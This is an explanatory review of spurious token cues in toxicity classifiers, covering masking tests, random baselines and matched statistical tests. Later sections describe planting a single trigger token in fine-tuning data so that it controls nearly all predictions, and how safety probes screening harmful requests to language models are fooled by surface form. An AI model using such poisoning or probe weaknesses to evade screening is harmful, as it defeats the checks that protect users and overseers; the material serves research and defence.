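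Schwartz and Stanovsky qualify the third view in two ways. When there is too little context, they would often prefer a model that declines to answer. They gave a version of RoBERTa a review in which the writer said only that, to their great surprise, the film turned out different than expected. The model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise". A moderation system could instead pass such cases to a person. They also make an exception for social biases, where developers have good reason to stop a model from using a correlation even if it is accurate. If speakers of African American English used "you" or "!" more often than other people, a classifier that counted these tokens as evidence of abuse could treat those speakers unfairly, even if the tokens made it more accurate.

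### How good a case each token has

The ten tokens differ greatly in the information they could give a reader. The table lists the strongest cases first. The ratings are judgments about meaning, and only the flip rates come from the experiment.

| Token | Flip rate | What it can contribute | Case for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | 5.0% | demeans a person or group | strong |
| "white" | 33.3% | forms an insult with "trash"; can name a target or a favoured group | strong in such phrases, weak elsewhere |
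| "you" | 13.6% | directs an insult at the reader | fairly strong next to hostile words |
| "@" | 10.5% | tags the target, or merely the author of a retweet | mixed |
| "!" | 7.6% | adds force or hints at sarcasm | mixed |
| "is" | 12.5% | connects an insult to its target | weak |
| "the" | 12.7% | can present a group as a single block | very weak |
| full stop | 12.1% | reflects the writer's style | very weak |
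| colon | 11.1% | introduces a quotation | almost none |
| "&" | 7.1% | joins two words | almost none |

"Trash" arguably should not have been counted among the suspect tokens, because when it describes people it indicates toxicity as directly as the lexicon words that Pezeshkpour and colleagues set aside. The rewritten comments in UNMASK show that BERT relies on "you", but not how much reliance would be justified.

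On this view, "is" carries information because masking it can hide whether a tweet contains an insult. In "he [MASK] trash", the missing word could be "is", but it could also be "hates" or "collects", which would insult nobody. But a reader would usually guess the right word from the rest of the tweet.

Even "the" may carry some information. Davidson and colleagues mention an earlier detector of antisemitism that looked for a determiner (a word such as "the", "a" or "these") followed by "jewish" and a noun. But the useful information in that pattern comes from the group name, and few tweets that contain "the" also name a group in this way. The only precedent for using the full stop is the Yahoo system, which counted full stops, but there is no report of whether they helped. The colon and the ampersand have no comparable role in abuse.

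The four incidental tokens with the stronger case for carrying real information, "you", "@", "!" and "is", have an average flip rate of 11.05%. That is about the same as the 10.75% average for the other four, "the", the full stop, the colon and "&". If the flips mostly reflected real information, the first group should flip noticeably more labels. A flip rate also depends on how many tweets are near the decision boundary, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but it doesn't support the third view.

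### How far a weak cue should move a label

A cue can be real and still deserve little weight. In an invented example, "you" occurs in 40% of toxic tweets and 25% of harmless ones. Seeing the word should multiply the odds of toxicity by 40/25, or 1.6. If the other words in a tweet put the probability of toxicity at 45%, "you" should raise it to 57%. If they put it at 5%, "you" should raise it only to 8%, which is far too low for a toxic label.

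A classifier that weighted "you" correctly would therefore change its label when the word was removed only if the rest of the tweet put the probability between 38.5% and 50%. The word would raise that to between 50% and 61.5%, so the classifier would be wrong about roughly 44% of these tweets. If they made up 13.6% of the tweets containing "you", the measured flip rate, they alone would produce errors in about 6% of those tweets. The classifier's error rate over all test tweets was 8.9%. The real information in "you" could be just enough to explain its flip rate, but only if two thirds of the errors came from this narrow range or the word is a stronger cue than assumed here.

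The same calculation gives a much less plausible result for "the". If the word multiplied the odds by 1.1, a correct weighting would flip only tweets that the other words had placed between 47.6% and 50%. To reach the measured flip rate of 12.7%, one in eight of the tweets containing "the" would have to fall within that 2.4-point range. It is much more likely that the classifier gives "the" too much weight, or that [MASK] itself changes the prediction.

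## What the random-token baseline rules out

The random-token baseline tests whether masking a particular token flips more labels than masking a random one. In the figures that Pezeshkpour and colleagues report, it does for all ten suspect tokens. For example, masking "the" flipped 12.7% of the tweet classifier's labels, while masking a random token flipped 1.8%. If [MASK] disturbed the classifier equally wherever it appeared, the two rates would have been the same.

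The random-token baseline rules out the simplest version of the second view, in which the placeholder has the same effect on every tweet, but not an effect that varies with the number of masks, their position or the kind of tweet. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the random edits and the suspect edits differed only in the token they hid.

### How random baselines came into use

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) scores a word by erasing it and measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. It then averages this score over all the test sentences that contain the word. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.5, the score for that sentence is 5.6, and if the drop is from 0.99 to 0.5, the score is 68. In one of the paper's sentiment classifiers, "wonderful"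 scored 9.5 and "love" 1.7.

Such scores rank words only against one another. Erasing almost any word changes the probability a little, and Li and colleagues did not erase random words to see how much. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), which appeared six months earlier, had already compared deleting the words that a scoring method ranked highest with deleting random words, averaging the random deletions over ten runs. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) used the same kind of comparison on two topic classifiers in *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* In one of two tests in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), a gradient-based scoring method did worse than random deletion.

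Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied the idea to label flips. They studied attention weights, which determine how much each part of a text contributes to the network's summary of it. For each test document, they removed the part with the highest weight and recorded whether the label flipped. They then put it back, removed a different part at random, and checked again. The table gives the results for one of their four datasets.

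| | Random part flips the label | Random part does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Top part flips the label** | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| **Top part does not** | 1.3% | 89.6% |

The comparison depends on the documents in which only one of the two removals flipped the label, because the others don't show which part mattered more. In 8.7% of documents, only removing the top part flipped the label, and in 1.3%, only removing the random part did. Counting the documents in which both removals flipped it, the totals are 9.2% for the top part and 1.8% for a random part, which happens to equal the random rate in the tweet experiment. The tweet paper reports only totals like these, so readers can't tell whether the tweets that flipped when "the" was hidden would also have flipped with a random token hidden.

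Serrano and Smith also found that a ranking can beat random order and still do worse than another ranking. Removing parts in order of attention weight often flipped the label sooner than removing them in random order. But for most of the models that took context into account, ordering by gradient needed fewer removals than ordering by attention weight in more than half of the documents.

### What random removal does by itself

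DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) included random removal in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations. They ranked tokens with a scoring method, deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and averaged the resulting drops in the predicted label's probability. The "random" column of the table below gives the average over ten runs with random scores. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's output on many altered versions of a text.

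| Task | Average tokens per text | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 16 | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |
| Common-sense questions | 28 | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 |
| Questions about a passage | 303 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| Fact checking | 327 | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |

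On the common-sense questions, deleting the tokens with the most attention lowered the probability by 0.080, while deleting random tokens lowered it by 0.072. The first drop alone is therefore weak evidence that the high-attention tokens mattered. Random deletion had the largest effect in the two tasks with the shortest texts, so a baseline from one set of texts may be wrong for another. This could be a problem for tweets, which are short and vary in length.

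The "10 runs" behind the 1.8% figure in the tweet experiment were probably ten draws of random tokens rather than ten newly trained classifiers. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace worked on both that paper and the benchmark, where the ten runs were ten sets of random scores.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues later made the comparison stricter in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). They masked the top-scoring 10% of tokens, retrained the model on the masked texts, recalculated the scores, and continued in steps of 10%. They also masked the same percentages at random, trained each model with five random seeds, and counted a scoring method as faithful only if accuracy fell significantly below the random curve. Integrated gradients, one of the methods that picked the suspect tokens in the tweets, passed easily with RoBERTa on sentence pairs but did worse than random with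 an older kind of network on the same data. Retraining makes [MASK] familiar to the model, but Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it evaluates a type of model rather than a particular classifier. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by fine-tuning the classifier on masked text from the start and then applying the same rule.

The random baseline is still standard. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports a test that masks the same number of features at random and averages over three seeds. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) compared the top-scoring token of each medical exam question with 20 random tokens from the same question. They note that this control matches the number of tokens and how they are hidden, but not the tokens' position or meaning.

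In all of these recent tests, the random edits hide as many tokens as the edits they are compared with. The tweet paper doesn't establish even that these counts match.

### Several masks against one

If the team masked every "!" in a tweet, the extra masks could have raised the flip rate by themselves. Suppose that each mask has an independent 1.8% chance of flipping the label, whatever it hides. The chance that at least one of m masks does so is

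1 − 0.982^m

| Number of masks | Expected flip rate | Suspect with a similar measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | – |
| 4 | 7.0% | "&" (7.1%) |
| 5 | 8.7% | "!" (7.6%) |
| 6 | 10.3% | "@" (10.5%) |
| 7 | 11.9% | full stop (12.1%) |
| 8 | 13.5% | "you" (13.6%) |

Five masks would produce a rate above the one measured for "!", even if the classifier did not use exclamation marks as a cue. Rows of five are fairly common in angry or excited tweets. A tweet could also contain six full stops if it had two ellipses, but hardly any tweet contains "you" or "the" eight times. With two masks the expected rate is only 3.6%, so repeated masking could explain the result for "!" and part of the result for full stops, but not the results for the function words.

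The assumption of independence is crude. If tweets are spread evenly near the decision boundary, the flip rate grows in proportion to how far the masks push the probability. Five masks all pushing in the same direction would flip about 9% of labels. Five pushing in random directions would partly cancel, so they would move the probability only about √5 times as far as one mask and flip about 4%. The measured 7.6% for "!" lies between the two.

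### How few tweets there could be

The Wilson interval shows how much the missing tweet counts matter. It gives a range of true rates that are compatible with an observed share p of n texts:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

A 95% interval uses z = 1.96. The counts in this table are invented, but each gives a rate that Pezeshkpour and colleagues published.

| Token and published rate | Invented count | 95% interval |
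|---|---|---|
| "trash", 5.0% | 1 of 20 | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| "trash", 5.0% | 10 of 200 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| "white", 33.3% | 1 of 3 | 6.1% to 79.2% |
| "white", 33.3% | 10 of 30 | 19.2% to 51.2% |

The interval for "trash", based on one flip in 20 tweets, includes the baseline of 1.8%. The figure for "white" would be almost uninformative because there are only three tweets.

The published rates limit how bad this problem can be. A rate of 12.7%, rounded to one decimal place, requires at least 55 tweets, since 7 of 55 is the smallest count that produces it. The next table gives the smallest possible count for each suspect token. The last column gives the chance of seeing at least that many flips if masking the token really flipped only 1.8% of labels.

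| Token | Smallest possible count | Chance at a true rate of 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 7 of 55 | under 0.01% |
| full stop | 4 of 33 | 0.3% |
| "!" | 5 of 66 | 0.7% |
| "you" | 3 of 22 | 0.7% |
| "@" | 2 of 19 | 4.5% |
| "white" | 1 of 3 | 5.3% |
| "is" | 1 of 8 | 13.5% |
| colon | 1 of 9 | 15.1% |
| "&" | 1 of 14 | 22.5% |
| "trash" | 1 of 20 | 30.5% |

Even in the worst case, then, luck is a poor explanation for "the", the full stop, "!" and "you". It remains a possible one for the last five tokens in the table. (The calculation assumes that each rate comes from a single pass over one set of tweets. If the team averaged several passes, the smallest counts could be different.)

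The rates weakly suggest that some of the counts were small. Five of the ten match one divided by a whole number (1/3, 1/8, 1/9, 1/14 and 1/20). Nine of the rates are between 5% and 14%. Only 13 of the 91 values in that range, counted in tenths of a point, have this form, so we would expect about one match among the nine. There are four, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

### Tweets the classifier got wrong

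If the team ran the masking test only on the misclassified tweets it had used to identify the suspect tokens, the comparison with the random-token baseline could be badly misleading.

As an illustration, suppose that masking a random token flips 1% of the labels that are correct and 10% of those that are wrong. The classifier's error rate was 8.9%, so the random flip rate over all tweets would be

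0.911 × 1% + 0.089 × 10% = 1.8%

The published baseline is too low if the random masks went into all the tweets and the suspect masks only into misclassified ones. The right comparison for "the" would then be 12.7% against 10% for a random token, and "@" would be barely distinguishable from a random token. If the team masked the suspects in all the tweets that contained them, the published baseline is nearly right. Even if the classifier got a fifth of the tweets with "@" wrong, the random rate for them would be only 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%.

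Choosing suspect tokens and testing them on the same tweets causes another problem. Among thousands of tokens, some will score highly in a particular set of tweets by luck, and the same luck will affect the test if it uses those tweets. The direct remedy is to test the suspects on different tweets, which the team could have done by choosing them on its validation tweets and masking them on its test tweets.

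### Tweets that are easier to flip

Even without selection by error, tweets that contain a token differ from those that don't. Tweets with an "@" are often replies or retweets. The classifier might be less certain about quarrels between strangers than about song lyrics, in which case any mask would flip more of the tweets with an "@". Serrano and Smith found a similar difference between models. For most of their datasets, labels flipped sooner under random removal when the network ignored context. They attribute this to more brittle decision boundaries.

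Suppose that a quarter of the tweets contain an "@", and that masking a random token flips the labels of 6% of these tweets and 0.4% of the rest. The overall random rate is again 1.8%. The 10.5% flip rate from masking "@" should be compared with the 6% rate for tweets that contain an "@", which gives a ratio of less than two. Comparing it with the overall rate of 1.8% would give a misleading ratio of almost six.

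Differences between tweets can explain only part of the effect for common tokens. If a share s of the tweets contain a token, a random mask cannot flip more than 1.8%/s of them, or those tweets alone would push the overall rate above 1.8%. For random masks to reach the 12.7% seen for "the", the token would have to occur in no more than 14% of the tweets. The limit is 15% for the full stop and 13% for "you". These tokens are probably more common than that, although the paper gives no counts. Differences between tweets could therefore explain some of the excess for "the", but probably not all of it. They could explain much more for "white", "trash" and "&", which are rarer. The limit applies only if both kinds of mask were used on the same pool of tweets, so it does not rule out an effect from selecting misclassified tweets.

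### What the random masks landed on

The published random-token baseline probably includes slurs, which makes it harder for a suspect token to beat. When a random mask hides the insult itself, the label should flip. Suppose the average toxic tweet has 20 tokens, one of which is an insult, and hiding the insult flips the label 20% of the time. A random mask hits the insult once in 20 draws, which adds one percentage point to the random flip rate. If most tweets are like this, the other 95% of draws need to flip only 0.84% of labels to produce the total of 1.8%. Masking "the" would then flip 15 times as many labels as masking other inoffensive tokens, compared with seven times as many as the published baseline.

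Random masks sometimes land on the suspect tokens too, which creates a tension between the published figures. Let q be the share of all tokens that belong to the eight incidental suspects. If masking one of them flips 10.9% of labels, the unweighted average for the eight, these draws alone contribute 10.9% × q to the random rate. Since the random rate is 1.8%, q cannot exceed 16.5%, and at that value no other token could flip a label. If insults account for one percentage point of the random rate, as in the illustration, q can be at most 7.3%. In ordinary English prose, "the" and the full stop together usually make up more than that. People leave some of both out of tweets, but they add "@", "!" and colons.

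The figures are easier to reconcile if the two kinds of edit differed in more than which token was masked. The team may have masked every occurrence of a suspect token, in which case the flip rate for a single mask would be lower than the table suggests. It may have tested the suspects on tweets that were easier to flip. Or it may have left the suspects out of the random draws, in which case the 1.8% is a baseline only for other tokens. Counting the tokens in the sample would show how serious the discrepancy is. The discrepancy is a reason to treat the ratios of six or seven to one as upper estimates.

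### A matched test

A better test compares two edits of the same tweet. It needs no new data because the corpus is public, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues have released their code.

1. **Fix the suspects in advance.** Choose the tokens on one set of tweets and test them on another.

2. **Collect the tweets.** For each suspect, take every tweet in the second set that contains it, whether or not the classifier labels the tweet correctly. Record the number of tweets and the original predictions.

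3. **Mask the suspect.** Hide one occurrence, chosen at random if there are several. If the aim is to hide all of them, hide the same number of tokens in the next step.

4. **Mask a control token in the same tweet.** Restore the suspect first. The control should belong to the same word class and stand as close as possible to the same position. It should not be an insult or another suspect.

5. **Record the direction of each flip.** Keep changes from toxic to non-toxic separate from changes in the opposite direction, and from changes between "offensive" and "hate speech".

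6. **Compare the pairs.** Count b, the tweets that only the suspect mask flipped, and c, the tweets that only the control mask flipped. If the two masks are equally disruptive, each of these tweets is as likely to fall into one group as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. When b is larger than c, the two-sided p-value is

   p = 2 · Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), with k running from b to b + c

   This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

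7. **Correct for the number of suspects.** With ten tests at the usual 5% level, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one useless token passes by luck, if the tests are independent. Holm's method requires the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first failure.

Using one control per tweet keeps the arithmetic simple, but using several would give a steadier estimate. Controls from the same tweet don't count as separate observations, because a tweet near the boundary will tend to flip under all of them. Achara and colleagues therefore kept the 20 draws from each question together when they resampled their data to estimate the uncertainty.

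Word class matters because a missing verb damages a sentence more than a missing adverb, whatever the classifier has learned. Token frequency can matter too. *TAME* (2026) searches for the tokens in fine-tuning data that cause a language model to misbehave. For the model Qwen, phrases expressing unwarranted certainty seemed 2.6 times as common among the highest-scoring tokens as in the data overall. The median ratio fell to 1.10 when the comparison accounted for token rarity.

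A control can also be too similar to the suspect token. If the classifier has learned that articles in general are a sign of harmless tweets, then "a" is part of the same cue as "the", and using one as the control for the other would hide the effect. It is safer to use two controls, such as another article and a preposition, and to report both. Some suspect tokens, such as "@", have no good match, because no other token in a tweet introduces a name in the same way. Achara and colleagues avoided such cases by considering only tokens that contained a letter or a digit, but doing the same for the tweets would exclude half of the suspect tokens.

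### A worked example

Suppose 200 new tweets contain "the", and the experimenter masks "the" and then a control word in each.

| | Control mask flips the label | Control mask does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Masking "the" flips the label** | 4 | 18 |
| **Masking "the" does not** | 6 | 172 |

Masking "the" flips 22 labels (11%), and masking the control flips 10 (5%), so "the" is 2.2 times as disruptive as a similar word in the same tweets. Comparing "the" with a random token, using the general baseline of 1.8%, would have put the ratio at six.

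The paired test uses only the 24 tweets in which one mask flipped the label and the other did not. These split 18 to 6. A fair coin tossed 24 times splits at least that unevenly about 2.3% of the time, so p is 0.023. That would be significant at the usual 5% level if "the" were the only suspected cue tested. If "the" had the smallest p-value of ten suspected cues, the threshold would be 0.005, and the result would not be significant. With 600 tweets and the same proportions, the split would be 54 to 18, and p would be far below 0.005.

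A significant difference still leaves the direction open. Say that the classifier originally called 166 of the 200 tweets toxic and 34 non-toxic.

| Change of label | "The" masked | Control masked |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic to non-toxic | 11 of 166 (7%) | 5 of 166 (3%) |
| Non-toxic to toxic | 8 of 34 (24%) | 4 of 34 (12%) |
| Between the two toxic labels | 3 of 166 (2%) | 1 of 166 (1%) |

Masking "the" roughly doubles the flip rate in both directions. If the classifier treated the word as a consistent cue for toxicity, masking it should mainly have raised the rate of changes from toxic to non-toxic. More labels do change in that direction, but there were five times as many toxic predictions to begin with. This result suggests a general disturbance, such as the gap that a missing article leaves in a sentence.

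## Whether these cues matter on new data and in current models

Even a well-matched masking test on the tweets would show only how the classifier treats posts from its own corpus, where a spurious cue raises accuracy. The cue causes errors when a developer uses the classifier on another site. The models have also changed since 2021, and researchers now test language models far larger than BERT as moderators.

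### Training without the suspect words

If a classifier relies on shortcuts, removing them from its training data should help it on an unfamiliar platform. *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) tested this on hate speech datasets from Reddit, Twitter, the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Ramponi and Tonelli avoided datasets that began with a search for keywords or particular users, which is how the corpus in the masking experiment began. Between 5% and 11% of the posts in each dataset are hateful.

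They used PMI to find the tokens most closely tied to the hateful label, and sorted them into four kinds.

| | Concerns a minority | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** (useful evidence of hate) | slurs | swear words, "kill", "idiots" |
| **Spurious** | "muslim", "woman" | "people", "streets", "RT" |

On Twitter, "rt" had the third-highest score and "[user]" the fifth. "[user]" replaced every handle, so the classifier could not recognise individual accounts. The collection has 74,491 tweets, so it is much better evidence than the first hundred rows of the earlier corpus that retweets and mentions can correlate with hateful labels. It doesn't show whether the correlation is spurious. Hateful users may really retweet and mention people more often than others do, and the cue would then be informative on Twitter but useless on a forum without retweets.

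A BERT classifier labelled the harmless tweet "RT [user]: I'm mad at this" as hateful. The retweet header or the word "mad" may have caused the error, since both were tied to hate in the data. Ramponi and Tonelli do not report what the classifier predicted for the same tweet without its header.

Before fine-tuning, they either removed the spurious tokens from the training posts or masked them, replacing them all with one reserved token that never appears in the test posts. Here, masking is part of training, not a test. The table gives results for a classifier trained on Twitter posts and tested on Stormfront posts, followed by averages over all 12 combinations of a training platform and a different test platform. F1 is the average of the F-scores for the two labels. The false-positive rate covers only harmless posts that contain one of the spurious identity terms.

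| Change to the training posts | F1, Twitter to Stormfront | False positives | Average F1 | Average false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.68 | 40.17% | 63.98 | 23.62% |
| Non-identity tokens removed | 65.83 | 54.24% | 63.90 | 25.63% |
| Non-identity tokens masked | 67.11 | 36.85% | 63.90 | 23.16% |
| Identity tokens removed | 66.95 | 21.74% | 62.61 | 17.20% |
| Identity tokens masked | 63.13 | 11.59% | 62.03 | 11.80% |

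Masking the identity terms halved the average false-positive rate and lowered F1 by about two points. Masking or removing the other tokens had no comparable effect. Removing them raised F1 in seven of the 12 combinations and masking them raised it in five, mostly by less than a point. Masking them also lowered false positives on Stormfront by 3.3 points, but this is less than the typical variation between the three training runs.

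Removal made the Twitter classifier worse, with more false positives on all three of the other platforms. Ramponi and Tonelli suspect that deleting a token shifts its predictive value onto the words around it, so they proposed masking as an alternative. If "people" and "country" are deleted from hateful training posts, the classifier may rely more on "jews". Their false-positive rate would reflect this harm because it is calculated only on posts with identity terms. An error like the one on the angry retweet, which names no group, could affect only the F1 score.

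### The tokens that stayed in

These results provide little evidence about handles and punctuation because neither was on the removal list. The non-identity list has about 80 entries, more than 30 of which are word fragments such as "##s" and "##ing". It contains "mad", but not "rt", "[user]", "the", "you", "is" or any punctuation mark. "White" is on the identity list. In the angry retweet, the treatment would have affected only "mad".

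This is because of how Ramponi and Tonelli selected tokens. They rescaled the PMI scores on each platform to run from 0 to 1, reduced their skew with a logarithm and averaged them over the four platforms. They then took the 200 highest-ranking tokens, all of which scored about 0.33 or more, and had two annotators judge each one with five example posts. Ignoring the logarithm, a token with the maximum score on Twitter and zero elsewhere would average only 0.25. Their paper gives "RT" as an example of a token that this ranking demotes.

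That makes this a poor test for shortcuts. A classifier can still rely on a token that correlates with hate on all four platforms when it moves from one to another, so there is little reason to expect that removing the token would improve it. Tokens that predict hate on only one platform are the most likely to fail on a new one, and the ranking discards many of them. Some tokens that stayed on the list, including "genocide", "racism" and "murdered", may also help a reader recognise hate.

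A better test would be to delete only "rt", "[user]" and the punctuation from the Twitter training posts, then compare the results on the other three platforms. It should also include a classifier trained after deleting an equal number of random tokens, because training on damaged sentences could itself reduce accuracy.

### Letting the model choose what to suppress

Some evidence on handles comes from sentiment classification. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026) trained RoBERTa on three of four collections (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets) and tested it on the fourth.

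Their method doesn't need a list of suspects. While the classifier is learning, a program scores each token by multiplying the network's final vector for it by the gradient of the training error. It flags the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens in each text, M, and adds a penalty to the error:

(1/|M|) · Σ a_i²

where a_i is the score of a flagged token. The classifier can reduce the penalty by relying less heavily on these tokens, but it still has to predict the right label. The full version of the method also replaces the flagged tokens with plausible alternatives and trains the network to represent the two texts similarly.

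The table shows the difference in F1 between the training collections and the tweets, which were by far the hardest of the four to transfer to.

| Version | F1 lost on tweets | Standard deviation over eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.244 | 0.015 |
| Penalty only | 0.244 | 0.023 |
| No penalty | 0.260 | 0.028 |
| Random tokens instead of high-scoring ones | 0.261 | 0.020 |

Choosing tokens by their scores rather than at random reduced the loss by 1.7 points, about the size of the variation between runs. On the three kinds of review, the differences between versions were even smaller. Four established methods of training for unfamiliar data lost between 0.238 and 0.264 on the tweets, so the new method is competitive but not clearly better.

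Harkare and colleagues report that the penalty lowers the scores of handles, hashtags and slang. For the test on tweets, however, the classifier had trained only on reviews, in which handles are presumably rare, so it had little opportunity to learn to associate "@" with praise or complaint. A high score for "@" here may mean only that the symbol is unfamiliar, though the model could still do better after learning to ignore it. The method also flags a quarter of the tokens in every text, whatever they are. In a short review, these could include "excellent", which the classifier ought to use.

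Researchers had originally hoped to use changes in a classifier's feature attributions to predict how much performance it would lose on new data. They calculated average integrated-gradients scores on the old and new data and measured the difference between them. Depending on the formula, this difference had a correlation of 0.21 or 0.007 with the actual loss. A developer therefore can't conclude from a change in attribution scores alone that a classifier will do badly on another platform.

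### One planted token

Larger models can learn a meaningless cue if it predicts the label reliably enough in the training data. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted dates, country names and HTML tags in training texts with one label and left the other texts unchanged. Their six main models ranged from 22 million parameters to 8 billion (Llama 3). The tasks included film reviews, financial text and common-sense questions, but not toxicity.

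They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the pretrained weights and training a small correction to them. The correction for each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-1 correction adds 8,192 weights and a rank-64 correction adds 64 times as many.

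In the simplest experiment, the team inserted a single date at a random position in every training text with a particular label. They then added a date to all 25,000 test texts, regardless of label.

| Training data | Texts predicted as class 0 | Texts predicted as class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted token | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date planted in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

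One token determined about 98% of the predictions. The cue worked wherever it appeared in the text, and the type of token made little difference.

A second experiment weakened the link between the tokens and the chosen label by planting them in only half of the texts with that label, but it added more to each text, up to 10% of its length. The next table shows how many points of accuracy the models gained on film reviews when the test reviews contained the same cue. A larger gain suggests that the model relied more on the cue.

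| Model | Parameters | Gain at rank 1 | Gain at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.14 | 6.97 |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.51 | 1.70 |
| Snowflake Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.61 | 4.02 |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.64 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that neither a larger model nor longer training solves the problem, though it would be fairer to say that neither eliminates it. The gain from the cue was below one point for Llama 3, and for the smallest model at rank 1 it fell from 20.14 to 5.27 points as training went from 500 to 30,000 steps. But a separate model with 24 billion parameters gained 12.3 points. A model that already classifies 95% of ordinary reviews correctly can gain at most five points from any cue, so a model with a small gain may still rely heavily on the cue.

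A planted date is a much stronger cue than a full stop in tweets. The team defines a spurious token by how little uncertainty about the label remains once the token is known to be present. With two equally common labels, the uncertainty starts at one bit. A date that appears with only one label reduces it to zero, while the full stop in the earlier invented example, with 54% of its occurrences in toxic tweets, leaves 0.995 bits. When the team checked unaltered datasets, most common tokens left nearly all of the uncertainty in place. These tests, like Chew and colleagues' experiment with "people", therefore concern an almost perfect cue rather than a slight skew.

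Paraphrasing the training texts with language models is a partial remedy that suits punctuation. The models usually dropped planted exclamation marks and markup, but often kept dates and names because these look like part of the meaning. In one test, a planted token could change 50.1% of predictions without paraphrasing and 18.8% with it.

### Probes for harmful requests

Some newer safety systems screen people's requests to a language model. This task differs from judging whether a post is toxic, but the classifiers can go wrong in similar ways. A probe is a simple classifier that labels a request as harmful or harmless based on the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes at some point in a text. It requires almost no extra computation because the model computes these numbers anyway.

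In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. When the training and test requests came from the same datasets, accuracy was above 98%. On harmful requests from two other datasets, it ranged from zero to 43.4%. Probes on larger models did no better. A probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recognised 0.5% of the harmful requests in one of these datasets and 0.4% in the other.

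The team then examined what the probes had learned. Naive Bayes, which only counts words and short phrases, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets, so those requests were easy to separate by wording alone. Next, the team used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A good probe should classify the new requests as harmless. The team also had GPT-4o paraphrase these innocent requests to change their form.

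| Model | Source of the requests | Original, harmful | Innocent, same form | Innocent, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

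The figures give the share of requests that the probe labelled correctly. The probe still labelled most of the innocent requests in the old form as harmful, and most of the errors disappeared when the form changed. The probes also depended on individual words. XSTest is a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the time.

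A simplified calculation shows how form can win out over content. Say that every harmful request in the training data is a command and every harmless one is a question. Let **a** be the amount by which harmfulness shifts the hidden state away from the midpoint of the data, and **b** the amount by which the command form shifts it. Harmful commands then lie at **a** + **b** and harmless questions at −**a** − **b**. A basic probe scores requests along the line between these two groups, in the direction **a** + **b**. A harmless command lies at **b** − **a**, so its score is

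(**a** + **b**) · (**b** − **a**) = |**b**|² − |**a**|²

If this is positive, the probe calls the command harmful. It makes the error whenever form shifts the hidden state further than harmfulness does.

When a cue coincides with the label only some of the time, the probe's direction becomes **a** + c**b**, where c is the correlation between the cue and the label. If the two shifts are at right angles, the score is c|**b**|² − |**a**|². If a full stop occurs in half of the texts, 54% of those texts are toxic, and the two labels are equally common overall, then c is 0.08. The full stop would have to shift the hidden state more than 3.5 times as far as toxicity does to outweigh toxicity in this way. A smaller shift could still change the classification of a borderline text.

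Wang and colleagues did not test punctuation separately. Their paraphrases changed word order, phrasing and probably punctuation together, so it isn't clear which of these the probes used. When asked directly, the language models classified requests with at least 96.5% accuracy, which Wang and colleagues took as a sign that the models understand harmfulness even though the probes don't capture it. But they report asking the models directly only about the original harmful and harmless datasets, not about the innocent requests in the old form that had revealed the probes' weakness.

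### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Probes can also learn which collection a text came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of ordinary requests and attacks on language models, totaling 105,000 examples. Eleven of the datasets are either entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any sign that a text came from one of them also reveals its label. A classifier could do well by learning that text formatted like one archive's e-mails is always harmless.

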